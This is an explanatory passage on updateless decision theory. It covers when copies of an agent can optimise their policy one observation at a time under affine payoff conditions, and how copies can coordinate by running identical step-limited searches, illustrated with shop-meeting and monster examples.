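The search would be much easier if a copy could choose its action for each observation separately, as in UDT1.0. This works if the expected payoff is affine in the policy, meaning that a change in the response to one observation always has the same effect, whatever the policy does elsewhere. The value of a policy is then a constant plus a separate term for each observation:

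*V*(π) = *c* + Σ *v*ₒ(π(*o*)).

Picking the action with the largest term for each observation gives the best complete policy. With two shops and ten facts, this would take 1,024 simple comparisons.

The north-south town shows what the condition rules out. Suppose the copies don't care about meeting, and each crossing lowers the payoff by 1. The table shows how the average payoff changes if the policy makes copies that wake in the south cross instead of staying, with and without the 10 for meeting.

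| What counts | If copies waking in the north stay | If copies waking in the north cross |
|---|---|---|
| Walking only | −1 | −1 |
| Walking and meeting | +4 | −6 |

When only walking counts, the change has the same effect in both columns, so a copy in the south can decide to stay without considering the north. But when meeting counts too, crossing is a good choice in one column and a very bad one in the other. Affineness fails here because the copies' actions have to fit together, so the condition excludes the games in which copies need to coordinate.

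A weaker condition requires only the probability of each observation to be affine. What the agent does at one point then has a fixed effect on the chance of each observation at every other point. An environment can be described by listing these separate effects instead of what happens under every complete policy, which reduces the size of the description from double-exponential to exponential.

UDT1.0 can still go wrong under the weaker condition. Suppose an agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster. It gets 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared, and the chance that the monster is prepared equals the agent's own chance of fighting, *p*. The expected payoff is

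0.5(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.5 + 0.5*p* − *p*².

This is highest at *p* = 1/4, where it equals 9/16. An agent can't find this policy by asking whether fighting is better than the safe reward, because the answer depends on how likely it already is to fight.

The agent can still use affineness as an approximation, since a short stretch of a smooth curve is nearly straight. Starting from its current policy, it works out which action it should take more often, shifts the policy slightly towards that action, and repeats. But this is another local search, so it too can get stuck at "nearest shop".

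### Stopping at the same point

Copies can coordinate without finding the best policy, as long as they find the same one. If they start from the same policy, try the same changes in the same order, break ties the same way and stop after the same number of steps, they will finish with the same policy. If the search picks random starting points, the copies also need the same random numbers.

*Decentralized MCTS via Learned Teammate Models* (2020) makes a similar point about teams of artificial agents. Agents running the same algorithm can each evaluate every combination of actions and then carry out their own part, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of agents. If twenty agents each choose between two shops, there are more than a million combinations.

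Copies that run matching searches get the average payoff that their search calculated, although this doesn't guarantee a good result. If one copy searches for longer, they may not get that average payoff.

Suppose meeting at the northern shop is now worth 11 and meeting at the southern shop is still worth 10. Each copy goes through the policies in the same order (nearest shop, farthest shop, always south, always north) and keeps the best so far. If both have time for only three policies, they choose "always south" and average 9. If both have time for all four, they choose "always north" and average 10. If only one copy gets to the fourth, that copy always goes north while the other always goes south. They never meet but still make one crossing in total on average, so their expected payoff is −1.

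Nesov's objection about unequal resources applies here, but the copies can avoid the problem if they know how far the slower one will get. Both should stop after a fixed number of steps that the slower copy can complete, rather than after a fixed number of minutes. The faster copy then has to ignore any better policy it finds later.

If neither copy knows the other's speed, their shared procedure can update their answer only at checkpoints, such as after 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 steps. Copies that manage 1,100 and 1,900 steps will both use the answer from step 1,000. Copies that manage 1,900 and 2,100 steps could still go to different shops.
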